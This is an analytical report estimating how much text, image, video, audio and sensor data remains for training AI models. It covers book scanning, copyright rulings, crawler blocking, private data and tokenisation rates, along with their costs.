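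Other companies appear to be doing the same. *AI companies are buying up old books* (Toohey, 2026) describes a bookseller whose weekly sales rose from about 20 books to hundreds after April 2026, to buyers who ignored the price. Sellers suspected AI companies were the buyers, but online marketplaces hide buyers' names. For *We Tracked a Shipment of Rare Books* (Maiberg, 2026), a seller hid a tracking device in an order of about 1,000 books. The order ended up at an Amazon warehouse in Las Vegas where, according to employees, staff cut and scan books. Amazon said only that it buys books to help develop and improve its products.

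In *Inside the Warehouse Where Amazon Scans and Destroys Books for AI Training* (Maiberg, 2026), a warehouse employee describes German and Russian books, library discards and whole pallets of Japanese books. By the employee's account, other staff scanned the barcodes and removed duplicates before anyone cut the spines, so Amazon evidently wants titles it does not already have. Books printed before 2022 are also useful because they contain no AI-written text.

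In July 2026, 404 Media's *AI Companies Are Buying Tons of Old Books* reported that ISBNdb, a book-database company, was offering to source printed books for AI developers. 404 Media reported in a follow-up that, nine days later, ISBNdb said it had never bought, scanned or sold a book and that its web page had been a test of market interest. This story has been repeated more widely than that of the tracked shipment, but it is weaker evidence because the offer suggests that somebody expected demand, while the shipment shows an actual purchase.

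### What have the courts allowed?

The lawsuit also settled, for now, which of these methods a US developer can use. In June 2025 the US District Court for the Northern District of California held that training Claude on the authors' books was fair use, an exception in copyright law that allows some copying without permission. The court also allowed Anthropic to scan books it had bought, but did not excuse the pirated copies, even those the company wanted for training.

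Judge William Alsup's reasoning on scanning depended on the number of copies. "The print original was destroyed. One replaced the other," he wrote, in a passage quoted in PPC Land's *Court finds fair use in AI training but rejects piracy defense*. Cutting off a book's spine makes scanning faster, and after this ruling destroying the book also has a legal advantage. A developer who scanned borrowed books and returned them would be adding copies, and could not rely on the same argument.

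Anthropic settled the case for $1.5 billion. The settlement covered the LibGen and PiLiMi downloads, according to Fortune (2026). For about 1 trillion tokens, that is $1,500 per million tokens, about twenty times the estimated cost of buying and scanning.

The ruling comes from one trial judge, and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review it. The authors did not allege that Claude had given users copies of their books, so the judge did not have to rule on that situation. Courts outside the United States apply different rules.

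Licences avoid the legal risk but can be far more expensive than scanning. In 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered a three-year AI licence for some of its titles at $5,000 each, half of it for the author. That is about $35,000 per million tokens for a book of Books3's average length, or 500 times the scanning cost. After the ruling, a developer has little reason to pay that much for a book it can buy second-hand. Licences make more sense for text that nobody sells in print. Google reportedly agreed in 2024 to pay Reddit $60 million a year for access to its posts. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that Reddit's users write 75 billion tokens a year, so Google would be paying about $800 per million new tokens.

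### Websites that block crawlers

While developers digitise old text, they are losing access to some new text online. Websites can ask crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt, and they can forbid copying in their terms of service. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre et al., 2024) examined the sites behind C4, a widely used training set built from Common Crawl. In one year, robots.txt restrictions came to cover about 5% of C4's tokens and 28% of those from its most actively maintained important sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4's tokens.

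The delay formula also applies to lost text. If developers lost 28% of the usable web, the shortage would arrive four to five months earlier, and if they lost 45%, eight months earlier. Blocking could cancel out the entire gain from printed books. The 28% and 45% figures are more than two years old and probably understate the problem now. Since July 2025, Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, has blocked AI crawlers by default for new customers.

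Blocking crawlers most affects new writing, especially news and other professional work. It has less effect on text that someone has already copied. For example, Common Crawl's older snapshots remain available. Crawlers can also ignore robots.txt, which is only a request. OpenMined, a foundation that promotes networks for sharing private data, warns in *No, AI hasn't run out of data* that publishers who block all automated visitors also shut out archives and researchers.

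### Private messages and company records

The largest untapped stock of text is private. Villalobos and colleagues put the total on closed platforms such as Facebook at about a quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens, and the total on messaging apps at about the same. They estimate that using both would delay a shortage of training text by about a year and a half.

No developer could get close to that much. The total for closed platforms is an extrapolation, and the largest sites hold far less. Facebook has about 100 trillion tokens, Twitter 17 trillion and Instagram 8 trillion. Meta would gain 108 trillion tokens from Facebook and Instagram, which it owns. If a tenth of that were good enough to train on, it would postpone a data shortage by about six weeks. Competitors would gain nothing unless Meta sold them the data.

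Messages are even less accessible. WhatsApp encrypts them so that only the sender and recipient can read them, which leaves Meta with no readable archive to train on. The quality of this text is also doubtful. The average WhatsApp message has fewer than six words, the average Facebook comment has 26 tokens, and both often make little sense out of context.

Email could be larger than either. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that it produces 625 trillion tokens a year, assuming that people send 300 billion emails a day and that one in ten is unique and has 50 words. They compare this with the total stock on closed platforms, although it is only one year's output. Ten years at that rate would produce about 6 quadrillion tokens. Even if developers could use all of it along with the platforms and messages, the delay would be only about three years.

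Privacy law and memorisation are further obstacles to training on private messages. Under European law, a company needs a legal basis for each use of personal data, and people who wrote to a friend did not expect their messages to train an AI system. A model can also memorise its training text, so one trained on private messages might repeat them to strangers. In the Anthropic case, the judge assumed that the models had memorised books almost word for word.

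The prompts people type into chatbots are a private source of text that developers already have. OpenMined puts ChatGPT's traffic at around 2.5 billion prompts a day in mid-2025. If the average prompt has 40 tokens, users enter more than 36 trillion tokens a year, as much as Qwen3's entire training set. Many prompts are repetitive or contain pasted text, and privacy settings keep some out of training, but the supply grows as chatbot use grows.

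Brokers are also urging companies to sell their emails, documents, Slack messages and support tickets to AI labs, with talk of fees up to $2 million, according to Newsroom America's November 2026 summary of a WIRED report. The summary mentions no completed deals.

A company with 1,000 employees who each write 2,000 words a day, 250 days a year, would accumulate roughly 6 billion tokens in a decade. A $2 million fee for that text works out to about $320 per million tokens, more than four times the price of scanned books. Text from about 2,000 such companies would match the low estimate for all printed books and cost around $4 billion. Buyers paying that much would presumably want information that books lack, such as how an engineer handled a complaint and whether the repair worked. Sellers would first have to remove customers' personal details and trade secrets, which could make the records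 much less useful.

OpenMined gives a far larger estimate of private data, claiming that AI has used less than 0.01% of all data and that the rest exceeds 180 zettabytes. If all of that were text at 4 bytes a token, it would be about 15 million times the estimated amount of text on the whole web. Nearly all of it must therefore be something other than human writing, so the figure is of little use for estimating how much text remains.

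### China's shortage of Chinese text

The scarcity of text varies by language. *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026) gives figures of 1.3% of web content for Chinese and 49% for English. If that share holds for text, the indexed web has about 7 trillion Chinese tokens, of which 1 or 2 trillion might be worth training on. Much Chinese writing is on platforms such as WeChat and Douyin, which do not share it with outside developers, and publishers have begun to ban AI training on their content.

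In June 2026 China's National Data Administration announced a plan to build validated training datasets by 2028 for manufacturing, energy, healthcare, finance, agriculture, self-driving vehicles and robots. These datasets would help specialised systems more than they would add to the supply of ordinary Chinese prose. However, a state can press hospitals and factories to pool data that elsewhere stays divided among separate owners.

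Chinese developers have built large training sets despite the shortage of Chinese text. Qwen3's 36 trillion training tokens are about five times all the Chinese text in this estimate, so most of them must be in other languages or come from other sources. The shortage is more likely to hurt a model's knowledge of Chinese law, literature or local affairs than its general ability.

### Paying people to write

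Developers could also pay for new text. The estimate of 70 trillion words a year from 10 million typists rests on this sum:

10 million × 40 words × 60 minutes × 8 hours × 365 days ≈ 70 trillion words

A year's typing would come to nearly 90 trillion tokens, almost as much as all the distinct, usable text on the indexed web, but only if people worked every day of the year and composed as fast as they type. With 250 working days and a more realistic 2,000 words a day, the same workforce would produce 5 trillion words, or about 6 trillion tokens. At $30,000 a year each, they would cost $300 billion.

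The table compares this with the prices above. Every row rests on rough assumptions, so only the large differences mean much.

| Source of text | Assumption | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Second-hand books, scanned | $10 a book | about $70 |
| Company records | $2 million for a decade of records from 1,000 people | about $320 |
| Reddit licence | $60 million for a year's new posts | about $800 |
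| Pirated books, after the settlement | $1.5 billion for 7 million copies | about $1,500 |
| Paid typing at full speed | $300 billion for 70 trillion words | about $3,400 |
| Licensed books | $5,000 a title | about $35,000 |
| Paid writing at 2,000 words a day | $30,000 a year per writer | about $48,000 |

At $48,000 per million tokens, a trillion tokens of new writing would cost $48 billion. Paid writing makes sense only in small amounts, for material that a developer cannot find elsewhere, such as a specialist's worked solutions to hard problems. Judge Alsup mentioned staff writers as one way Anthropic could have taught its models good prose without using books. The company concluded that books were the most cost-effective way to build a world-class model, which is consistent with these figures.

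## How much do the images, video and audio already online add?

Developers can also train on the images, video and audio already online. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that images and video would add about 400 trillion tokens to the public stock, and audio another 50 to 100 trillion. The indexed web has about 500 trillion tokens of text, so this would roughly double the supply and, by the delay formula, postpone a shortage by a little under a year. However, the estimate depends almost entirely on how many tokens a picture or a second of video counts as, and published values range from 2 to more than 100,000.

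### Counting pictures and seconds

Epoch AI based its video estimate on YouTube, which had around 14 billion videos averaging 615 seconds, or 8.6 trillion seconds in total. It rounded this up to 10 trillion seconds for the whole internet. For images, it used a forecast that people take about a trillion photographs a year, which suggests a stock of around 10 trillion. Many of those photographs are never uploaded, so the number online could be much smaller.

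To convert pictures into tokens, Epoch AI used one of the most compact image encoders available. It reduces a picture of 256 by 256 pixels to 32 tokens, each chosen from a list of 2,048 codes. A text tokeniser typically chooses from about 65,000. It takes 11 bits to pick one of 2,048 codes and 16 bits to pick one of 65,000, so each image token counts as 11/16 of a text token:

32 × 11/16 = 22 tokens per image

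The researchers gave each second of video the same value. Twenty trillion images and seconds at 22 tokens each come to 440 trillion tokens.

Most online audio accompanies video and largely repeats what the video conveys, so Epoch AI counted only audio without video. Much of this is podcasts, whose 143 million episodes last about 350 billion seconds. Spotify's 100 million songs add 24 billion. Allowing for other recordings, the total is 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds. Good compression software can store a second of audio in under 1,500 bits, or about 94 text tokens at 16 bits each, so all of it comes to roughly 50 to 100 trillion text tokens.

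Epoch AI writes in its summary of "plausibly tripling" the data available for training, but its central figures total about 1,000 trillion tokens, which would only double it.

### Why do two estimates from the same organisation differ?

In their paper on the stock of text, also from Epoch AI, Villalobos and colleagues estimate 300 trillion tokens for images and 1,350 trillion for video. The two image estimates are close, and both assume 10 trillion pictures. Villalobos and colleagues count 30 tokens per picture, a compromise between low and high estimates.

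The video figures differ by a factor of six, mainly because the researchers drew opposite conclusions from the same statistic, that YouTube accounts for about 7% of internet traffic. Villalobos and colleagues divided YouTube's tokens by 7% to estimate the internet's total, assuming that a site's share of content matches its share of traffic. The other estimate rests on the view that 7% is a large share for one site, and that the internet therefore has little more video than YouTube does. Traffic is weak evidence for either conclusion because it depends on how often videos are watched as well as how much video exists.

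Villalobos and colleagues also made an arithmetic error. They assumed that people upload 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, or about 1 trillion seconds a year. Ten years of that at 30 tokens a second is 300 trillion tokens, but the paper's figure is 100 trillion. Correcting the error would raise their total for all video to about 4,300 trillion.

### How many tokens are in a picture?

Existing models use far more than 22 tokens per image. Chameleon, a 2024 model from Meta, used 1,024 for an image of 512 by 512 pixels. OpenAI charged customers for 255 tokens when they submitted an image of that size to GPT-4o. The current Gemini 3 and Gemini 4 models allow 1,120 tokens per image by default, 70 per frame of video and 25 per second of audio, according to Google's programming guide *Media resolution*. These limits apply to material that users submit, and training may use different ones.

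Encoding an image in more tokens does not add information to it. Gemini uses 280 tokens for a photograph at its lowest setting and 2,240 for the same photograph at its highest. The extra tokens preserve more of the photograph's detail, which helps with small print. For scanned documents, Google recommends 560 tokens a page because a higher setting rarely improves the reading of ordinary text.

A compact tokeniser saves tokens by discarding detail, which a model trained on those tokens then cannot learn. Thirty-two tokens of 11 bits each come to 44 bytes, while the uncompressed picture takes up almost 200,000. Software can rebuild a convincing picture from those 44 bytes, but much of the texture is made up, and a street sign in the background may become illegible.

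A tokeniser that discards little has the opposite problem. In January 2025 NVIDIA announced Cosmos, a set of models that generate video for training robots and self-driving cars, and said it had trained them on 9,000 trillion tokens from 20 million hours of footage. That is 125,000 tokens a second. *NVIDIA Cosmos video dataset* shows how such a number could arise. If the footage is high-definition, with 30 frames a second, and each token covers a block of 8 by 8 pixels over 8 frames, then:

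(1,920 ÷ 8) × (1,080 ÷ 8) × (30 ÷ 8) ≈ 121,500 tokens per second

When video is split into blocks of a fixed size, a blank wall gets as many tokens as a page of print, and a model learns very little from most of those tokens. Counted this way, the 20 million hours of footage would hold 18 times as many tokens as all the text on the indexed web. At 22 tokens a second, the same footage would hold 1.6 trillion tokens, about a tenth of Llama 3's training set.

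NVIDIA trained its later Cosmos 3 model on 20 trillion tokens, including nearly a billion images and 400 million real and synthetic videos, according to Axios' *Nvidia expands AI push with Cosmos 3 world model* (2026). The first Cosmos dataset had about 100 million clips after NVIDIA selected the useful parts. The number of clips rose about fourfold, while the published token count fell by a factor of 450 from 9,000 trillion. The earlier token count probably described the raw footage, which would explain some of the fall, and a more compact tokeniser may explain much of the rest.

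The table applies these rates to the same 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. The Gemini row assumes one frame a second.

| Rate | Tokens per image | Tokens per second of video | All images (trillion tokens) | All video (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest value considered in 2024 | 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 |
| Central value in 2024 | 22 | 22 | 220 | 220 |
| Highest value considered in 2024 | 290 | 290 | 2,900 | 2,900 |
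| Chameleon | 1,024 | – | 10,240 | – |
| Gemini 4, default | 1,120 | 70 | 11,200 | 700 |
| Cosmos, 2025 | – | 125,000 | – | 1,250,000 |

Counting a second of video as equal to a photograph probably overstates how much video adds. An hour of high-definition video takes up about a gigabyte, or 0.28 megabytes a second, while a high-resolution photograph takes up about 2 megabytes. If file size is a fair guide to information, a second of video contains a seventh as much as a photograph, or about 3 tokens. All online video would then add 30 trillion tokens instead of 220 trillion.

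Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* raised the estimate, suggesting that images, video and audio might enlarge the public stock tenfold or more at the token rates of existing tokenisers. If the stock of images and video is unchanged, that implies more than 200 tokens per image or second of video. A tenfold increase would postpone a shortage by 2.6 years, but most of that delay would not be real, because it comes from splitting the same images and video into more tokens.

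### Where does 20 quadrillion tokens come from?

The 2024 estimate has a very wide range. Epoch AI expected between 400 trillion and 20 quadrillion effective tokens to be available by 2030, with 80% confidence. The range came from a simulation, but the researchers also gave an example of how the upper end could come about:

1. The indexed web has 2 quadrillion tokens of text, close to the top of its range.
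2. The internet has 40 trillion images and seconds of video, twice the central figure, at 100 tokens each. That adds 4 quadrillion, for a total of 6 quadrillion.
3. The stock doubles by 2030, to 12 quadrillion.
4. Filters remove 80% of it, which leaves 2.4 quadrillion.
5. Developers train on the remainder ten times, which gives 24 quadrillion, or roughly 20.

The last step counts ten passes over the data as worth ten times the data. Using Villalobos and colleagues' fivefold cap on repetition, and 22 tokens instead of 100, reduces the total from 24 quadrillion to under 6 quadrillion, even with the high figures for everything else.

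Removing 80% may also be too lenient for video. Epoch AI based that figure on experience with web text. NVIDIA's 100 million selected clips each lasted between 2 and 60 seconds, so even if every clip had lasted a minute, they would have made up only 8% of the 20 million hours.

Developers may not want this much visual data. In the multimodal models Epoch AI looked at, images made up 10% to 40% of the training data. If a developer had 100 trillion tokens of usable text and added enough non-text data to make up 40% of the total, the dataset would grow to 167 trillion tokens. That would delay a shortage by about seven months. Using a larger share of non-text data makes sense only if the developer wants better visual abilities for their own sake, or if training on images also improves a model's use of language.

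### How much video do people upload?

A one-off doubling would matter less if the stock of video were growing as fast as training sets. The platforms publish few statistics, so the best independent evidence comes from random samples. Every YouTube video has an 11-character code, and *How big is YouTube?* (Zuckerman, 2023) describes finding videos by trying random codes, which it compares to dialling random telephone numbers. YouTube's search engine ignores capitalisation, so one search can test thousands of codes at once. From the share of attempts that found a video, the researchers estimated that YouTube had 13.3 billion public videos, with over 4 billion posted in 2023.

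The number of YouTube videos had reached 29 billion by December 2025, according to the research firm Omdia (Advanced Television, *Research*, 2026). That is consistent with YouTube's figure of more than 20 million uploads a day, or 7.3 billion a year. *TubeCensus* (2026), which counts videos channel by channel, gives a firm minimum of 4.4 billion but covers too few channels to test the higher figure.

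The number of videos more than doubled in two years, but their estimated total length hardly changed. Omdia estimates 280,000 years, or 8.8 trillion seconds, while Epoch AI calculated 8.6 trillion from the earlier sample. The methods differ, so the true increase could be larger. Still, over 90% of new uploads are Shorts, YouTube's short clips. If Shorts average 20 seconds and other videos ten minutes, a year's uploads total about 0.6 trillion seconds, or 160 million hours. The older figure of 500 hours uploaded a minute gives about 260 million hours a year.

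TikTok receives more footage than YouTube. In *Just Another Hour on TikTok*, Steel, Ruths and colleagues (2025) worked out how the company numbers its posts and used the numbering to collect nearly everything still available from one hour in April 2024, plus one minute from each hour of a full day. They estimated that people made 269 million posts that day. The videos averaged about 20 seconds, so a year at that rate would bring 2 trillion seconds, or around 550 million hours. Of 12 million posts from the sampled hour, the researchers could retrieve only 5.2 million, mostly because users had since deleted the others or made them private. At that rate, about 0.9 trillion seconds of each year's video would stay public.

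TikTok's size suggests that the 2024 estimate was wrong to assume that the internet has little more video than YouTube, but data from two platforms isn't enough to tell whether it has 14 times as much as YouTube. YouTube and TikTok together add 1.4 to 1.8 trillion seconds of public video a year, or 14% to 18% of the assumed stock. At 22 tokens a second, that is 32 to 40 trillion tokens a year, about the size of Qwen3's training set.

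Video is therefore growing faster than web text, but much more slowly than training sets, which more than double each year. The number of new YouTube videos rose by roughly 30% a year between 2023 and early 2026, though the hours of footage probably rose less because so many of the new videos are short. According to Omdia, some of this growth comes from AI-generated videos, so the totals overstate the amount of new footage recorded from the world.

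### Turning speech into text

A developer who wants only the words can transcribe the audio with speech-recognition software. People speak 100 to 160 words a minute, or about 2 to 3 tokens a second. If someone were talking throughout all 8.8 trillion seconds on YouTube, the transcripts would come to 26 trillion tokens at 3 tokens a second. Much of YouTube is music, gameplay or silence, so half of that, 13 trillion, is a more reasonable guess. Both figures are within the range for all the world's printed books.

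The 143 million podcast episodes would yield about another trillion tokens. Epoch AI's own example gives a much lower figure, partly because of an arithmetic error. Epoch AI multiplies 30 million podcasts by ten minutes and 3 tokens a second and gets 2.7 billion tokens, but the correct result is 54 billion. TikTok's public videos that stay online would add at most 2.6 trillion tokens a year.

Speech is wordier and more repetitive than edited prose, and transcription adds errors. If filters kept a fifth of the YouTube transcripts, as they do with web text, 3 to 5 trillion tokens would remain, enough to delay a shortage by two or three weeks. Transcripts may be more useful in languages with little writing online. Most of YouTube is not in English, according to the Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure's *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube* (2023).

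### Who can train on it?

Google owns YouTube and has by far the best access to its videos. Omdia analyst Daoud Jackson calls them the backbone of Gemini's video training data. Meta has the videos on Facebook and Instagram, and ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, also develops AI models. Other developers have to license footage, film their own or copy it from the platforms. NVIDIA's 20 million hours were a very large collection for a company without its own video platform, but less than 1% of the footage on YouTube.

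Copying videos from YouTube is becoming harder. Zheng, Keeney and colleagues (2026) report in *TubeStats and TokStats* that YouTube increasingly slows or blocks automated visitors, which they attribute partly to companies scraping videos for AI training. YouTube has also begun replacing its standard streaming system with one of its own, so popular download tools regularly stop working. Google can train on the videos without those tools, so the restrictions widen its lead.

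Even the platforms may have reasons not to train on some of this material. Zheng and colleagues found that many uploaders seem to be sharing moments with friends or family and do not expect a wider audience. Steel and colleagues estimated that 18% of TikTok videos feature children.

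## How much data do sensors produce, and how much of it could be trained on?

Security cameras, cars, satellites, watches and factory machines record all the time, whether or not anyone plans to look at the results. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) gives the largest estimate in circulation of what sensors in connected devices could add to training data, at 1e17 (100,000 trillion) tokens a year. That is about 200 times all the text on the indexed web. By the delay formula, one year of this data would postpone a data shortage by more than six years.

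The only source Bengio and colleagues cite for the sensor figure is *LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022), which describes a public dataset of 5.85 billion captioned images from the web. The paper contains no estimate of sensor data, so it does not support the figure. The whole dataset comes to 0.13 trillion tokens at 22 tokens an image, and only 6 trillion at the 1,024 tokens an image that Meta's Chameleon used. The citation comes at the end of a sentence that also covers images and video, so Bengio and colleagues may have meant it for the images alone. In that case the sensor figure has no source, and no other published derivation seems to exist.

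Other numbers in the same passage also look unreliable. The range for images runs from 10,000 tokens to 1,000 trillion, and the lower end must be a misprint. For high-quality text, Bengio and colleagues give about 10 trillion tokens and cite the 2024 revision of Villalobos and colleagues' study, but the figure matches the superseded 2022 estimate. Bengio and colleagues add that the difficulty with such data is its quality and relevance, not its quantity.

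### Can the figure be rebuilt?

A missing source doesn't make the figure wrong. At 22 tokens a second, Epoch AI's central value for online video, a camera that never stops recording produces:

22 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 ≈ 690 million tokens a year

About 145 million such cameras would produce 1e17 tokens, and the world has many more. In 2019 the research firm IHS Markit forecast that there would be over a billion security cameras by the end of 2021, more than half of them in China. A billion cameras would produce about 7e17 tokens.

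Counting all connected devices gives a similar answer. The research firm IoT Analytics estimated that there were about 21 billion at the end of 2025, including electricity meters and industrial robots. To reach 1e17 tokens a year, each device would have to contribute one token every seven seconds on average. A camera easily produces more than that, while a thermostat that reports the temperature every few minutes produces far less.

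So 1e17 is a plausible order of magnitude for what sensors record, but the answer depends heavily on the token rate. *Embodied AI == Unlimited Training Data* (2025), an essay on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, counts about 30,000 tokens a second for a high-definition camera, some 1,400 times more. It uses a version of NVIDIA's Cosmos tokeniser that turns each block of 16 by 16 pixels over 8 frames into one token:

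(1,920 × 1,080 × 30) ÷ (16 × 16 × 8) ≈ 30,000 tokens per second

At that rate, about 100,000 cameras would be enough. The essay's main claim is that one camera would need only 15.6 years to match the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, a dataset of filtered English web text. At 22 tokens a second, the same camera would need more than 21,000 years. The essay concedes that a video token and a text token are not equivalent, so the comparison means very little.

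The essay also proposes a formula in which the amount of data equals the number of sensors multiplied by time. An estimate of training data needs several more factors:

usable tokens = sensors × time × tokens per second × share kept × share legally available × share worth training on

The last three shares can each be very small, and multiplying them together makes the result smaller still.

No developer could train on 1e17 tokens in any case. Compute-optimal training on that many tokens would take 3e33 FLOP, 15,000 times as much as the largest run Epoch AI thought feasible by 2030. Epoch's largest run would use less than 1% of the supposed yearly supply. Even a developer with access to all the world's sensors would have to pick a small sample of their data, and the result would depend on how well it chose.

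Schuhmann and colleagues found a small-scale version of this limit when they trained image models on collections of 400 million and 2.3 billion pairs. The larger collection helped only when they used enough compute. After training on 3 billion examples, their smaller model recognised 58.7% of objects in a standard test with the smaller collection and 57.6% with the larger one. After 34 billion examples, it recognised 64.1% with the smaller collection and 65.5% with the larger one.

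### How much of the data survives?

Claims about unlimited sensor data often rest on totals from IDC, a market research company. IDC (2025) counts the data that people and machines create, capture, copy and consume in a year, so the same film counts again each time somebody streams it. IDC's total was 33 zettabytes for 2018 (Datanami, *Global DataSphere to Hit 175 Zettabytes by 2025, IDC Says*) and 64.2 zettabytes for 2020 (Redmond Channel Partner, *IDC*, 2021). A zettabyte is a trillion gigabytes. IDC's chief executive, Larini (2026), gives the newest figures in the presentation *Flying Blind*: 6.9 petabytes a second for 2025 and a forecast of 17.1 for 2029, or about 218 and 540 zettabytes a year.

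Most of this data is copies. Larini estimates that only a tenth of the total is original, which would be about 22 zettabytes in 2025. IDC found that less than 2% of the data from 2020 still existed in 2021, according to FutureCIO's *IDC calls for more storage to store data*. That leaves at most 1.3 zettabytes. The rest was either temporary, like a video call, or soon overwritten.

IDC also forecast, in Reinsel's *The Global DataSphere & Its Enterprise Impact*, that connected devices alone would create 79.4 zettabytes in 2025. This total can't be properly converted into tokens because, as Villalobos and colleagues point out, IDC does not divide its totals by modality. As a rough guide, high-definition video at a gigabyte an hour and 22 tokens a second takes up nearly 13,000 bytes per token. If all the device data were video of this kind and 2% of it were kept, that 2% would come to about 1.2e17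 tokens. This is very close to the figure from Bengio and colleagues, but the match may well be a coincidence, since the 2% describes data of every kind in an unusual year.

Owners delete sensor data because they rarely need it for long. Many security recorders overwrite their footage after about a month, so a billion such cameras would hold only about a twelfth of the video they record in a year. Other cameras record only when something moves, or analyse the picture themselves and send a short alert. Scientists discard an even larger share. At CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, filters reject more than 99.99% of the collisions in the main detectors within moments, because nobody could afford to store them all.

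Storage is cheap per token but expensive in total. A camera that records a gigabyte an hour produces 8.8 terabytes a year. At $20 a terabyte, the disks would cost about $175, or 25 cents per million tokens, compared with about $70 per million for scanned second-hand books. But the 145 million cameras needed for 1e17 tokens would fill about 1.3 zettabytes of disk, which is comparable to what the hard-disk industry ships in a year and would cost around $25 billion. Sending the video can cost much more than storing it. At $1 a gigabyte over a mobile network, it would cost almost $9,000 a year per camera.

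A camera could avoid most of this cost by turning the video into tokens itself. At 22 tokens a second, it would send only 44 bytes a second, or 1.4 gigabytes a year, and a single large data centre could store the output of all 145 million cameras. But a developer who later wanted to use a more detailed tokeniser would not have the original video.

### Do sensors grow as fast as training sets?

IDC's totals imply that the amount of data created each year grew by about 31% annually between 2018 and 2025, and its forecast implies growth of about 25% a year until 2029. Datanami's article gives a growth rate of 61%, but its totals imply only 27%. Hidary writes in *We're running low on data to train AI* that the world's data doubles every three to four years, a similar rate of 19% to 26% a year. The number of connected devices grew more slowly, by about 14% in 2025, according to IoT Analytics.

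Storage capacity is not catching up with data production. In 2021 IDC expected the world's storage capacity to grow by about 19% a year. In IDC's *Worldwide Global StorageSphere Forecast, 2025-2029*, research manager Adam Wright describes the expansion since then as marked by "uncertainty and restraint". The share of data that anyone keeps is therefore more likely to fall than to rise.

Training sets grew 2.4-fold a year, or by 140%. If a sensor source that grows by 25% a year exactly met the demand for training data today, it would meet about half of it a year later and a seventh of it after three years. Sensors could supply a very large stock of data, but at these rates the flow of new data would not keep up with demand. A developer could increase the supply faster for a while by keeping a larger share of what the sensors already record, as developers did with web text before 2024.

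### Security cameras

Security cameras produce by far the most tokens, but their footage is spread across recorders owned by shops, households, landlords, transport companies and police forces. The main exceptions are companies that store video from customers' home cameras, such as Amazon's Ring and Google's Nest.

The footage also comes with almost no text beyond the time, the location and perhaps a note that something moved. Schuhmann and colleagues started from 50 billion captioned pictures and discarded about 90% of them, mostly because a model scored the caption as a poor match for the picture. Security video has no captions to check, so a developer would have to train on it without text or use a model to generate descriptions of the scenes. Those descriptions would contain only what the model could already recognise.

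Privacy law restricts the reuse of this footage in most large markets. Under the European Union's data protection law, video of a recognisable person is personal data, and a shop that films customers to deter theft cannot simply sell the footage for another purpose. The EU's AI Act also forbids collecting faces indiscriminately from security footage to build a face-recognition database. Chinese law allows images from cameras in public places to be used only for public security, unless the people in them separately agree to another use. This restriction matters because China has the most cameras, but its government controls many of them and could presumably change the rules.

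The United States has no comparable federal law, but developers there still face some risk. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission accused Ring of letting staff watch customers' private videos and of using the videos to train algorithms without consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete the models and algorithms derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully. Having to delete a frontier model would harm its developer far more than a payment of that size.

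Anonymising this footage could make more of it available. Schuhmann and colleagues point to methods that blur faces or replace them with artificial ones without harming what a model learns from the pictures. But a number plate, a front door or a way of walking can also identify someone, and it would be hard to prove that a billion hours of video contain none of these.

### Cars

Cars are a more practical source because a manufacturer can collect from its whole fleet. As early as 2023, *Will We Have Enough Data?*, a summary of Epoch AI's first forecast, named widespread self-driving cars as something that could upset the estimates of how much video exists. Tesla has sold more than 8 million cars, most of them with about eight cameras. If 8 million of these cars drive for an hour a day, they record:

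8 million cars × 8 cameras × 3,600 seconds × 365 days × 22 tokens ≈ 1,850 trillion tokens a year

This is six times the effective stock of public text, and it is better labelled than security video. The car also logs its speed and how the driver steers and brakes, so a model can learn to predict what a person did in each situation. But the cameras overlap, and most driving follows the same few roads.

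Tesla does not collect most of this video. Its cars send only selected clips, usually of unusual events such as sudden braking, and owners can refuse to share them. In 2021 Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, described a training set of a million ten-second clips from eight cameras. At 22 tokens a second, that is less than 2 billion tokens, about a millionth of what the fleet in the example records in a year. Tesla has surely used more since then.

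Cars also film people who haven't agreed to be recorded, on the street and in owners' garages. Reuters reported in 2023 that Tesla employees had shared private recordings from customers' cars. Other developers would need a deal with a manufacturer to get the footage, and car makers building their own driving systems have little reason to help a competitor.

### Satellites and telescopes

Satellite images raise fewer privacy problems, and governments give many of them away. The United States has offered its Landsat images for free since 2008, and the EU also offers free images from its Sentinel satellites. Every image has a date and coordinates, so a developer can match it with maps, weather records or crop statistics.

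Satellites produce many bytes of data, but their images convert into relatively few tokens. NISAR, a radar satellite that the United States and India launched in 2025, produces around 80 terabytes of data a day, or 29 petabytes a year. The company Planet photographs nearly all the Earth's land every day, at about 3 metres a pixel. The land covers 150 million square kilometres, which is 17 trillion pixels at that resolution. Divided into pictures of 256 by 256 pixels, at 22 tokens each, these come to less than 6 billion tokens a day, or about 2 trillion a year.

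A satellite system that photographed the same area every day at 30 centimetres a pixel would produce 100 times as much, about 200 trillion tokens a year. No operator covers the whole planet every day at that resolution. Clouds also hide more than half of the land at any time, and most fields and deserts change little from one day to the next.

Telescopes produce even fewer tokens. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile takes around 1,000 images a night with a 3.2-billion-pixel camera. At the same conversion rate, each image is about a million tokens, so 300 clear nights would yield 0.3 trillion tokens. Scientists in the United States, Chile and partner institutions get most of the data two years before everyone else. The Square Kilometre Array, a pair of radio telescopes under construction in Australia and South Africa, should eventually store about 700 petabytes a year, but much of that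 will be measurements of faint signals buried in noise.

Encoding each picture in 22 tokens would probably lose the faint stars and slight changes in crops that scientists care about, so a useful scientific tokeniser might need many times more tokens. Even with a hundred times as many tokens per picture, Rubin would produce only 32 trillion tokens a year, less than Qwen3's training set.

### Watches, meters and factories

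A smartwatch measures movement many times a second and tracks its wearer's pulse. The number of tokens this produces depends almost entirely on how many we choose to use for each stretch of time. If half a billion people wear such a device all the time, one token per person per minute comes to about 260 trillion tokens a year, and one per second comes to nearly 16,000 trillion.

Apple, Google, Samsung and a few Chinese companies make most of these watches, but they can't necessarily use the readings. Apple encrypts health data in its cloud service and cannot read it under the usual security settings. In Europe, companies need explicit consent or another special legal ground to use health data. The main US medical privacy law covers hospitals and insurers but usually not watch makers, although some states have passed stricter rules.

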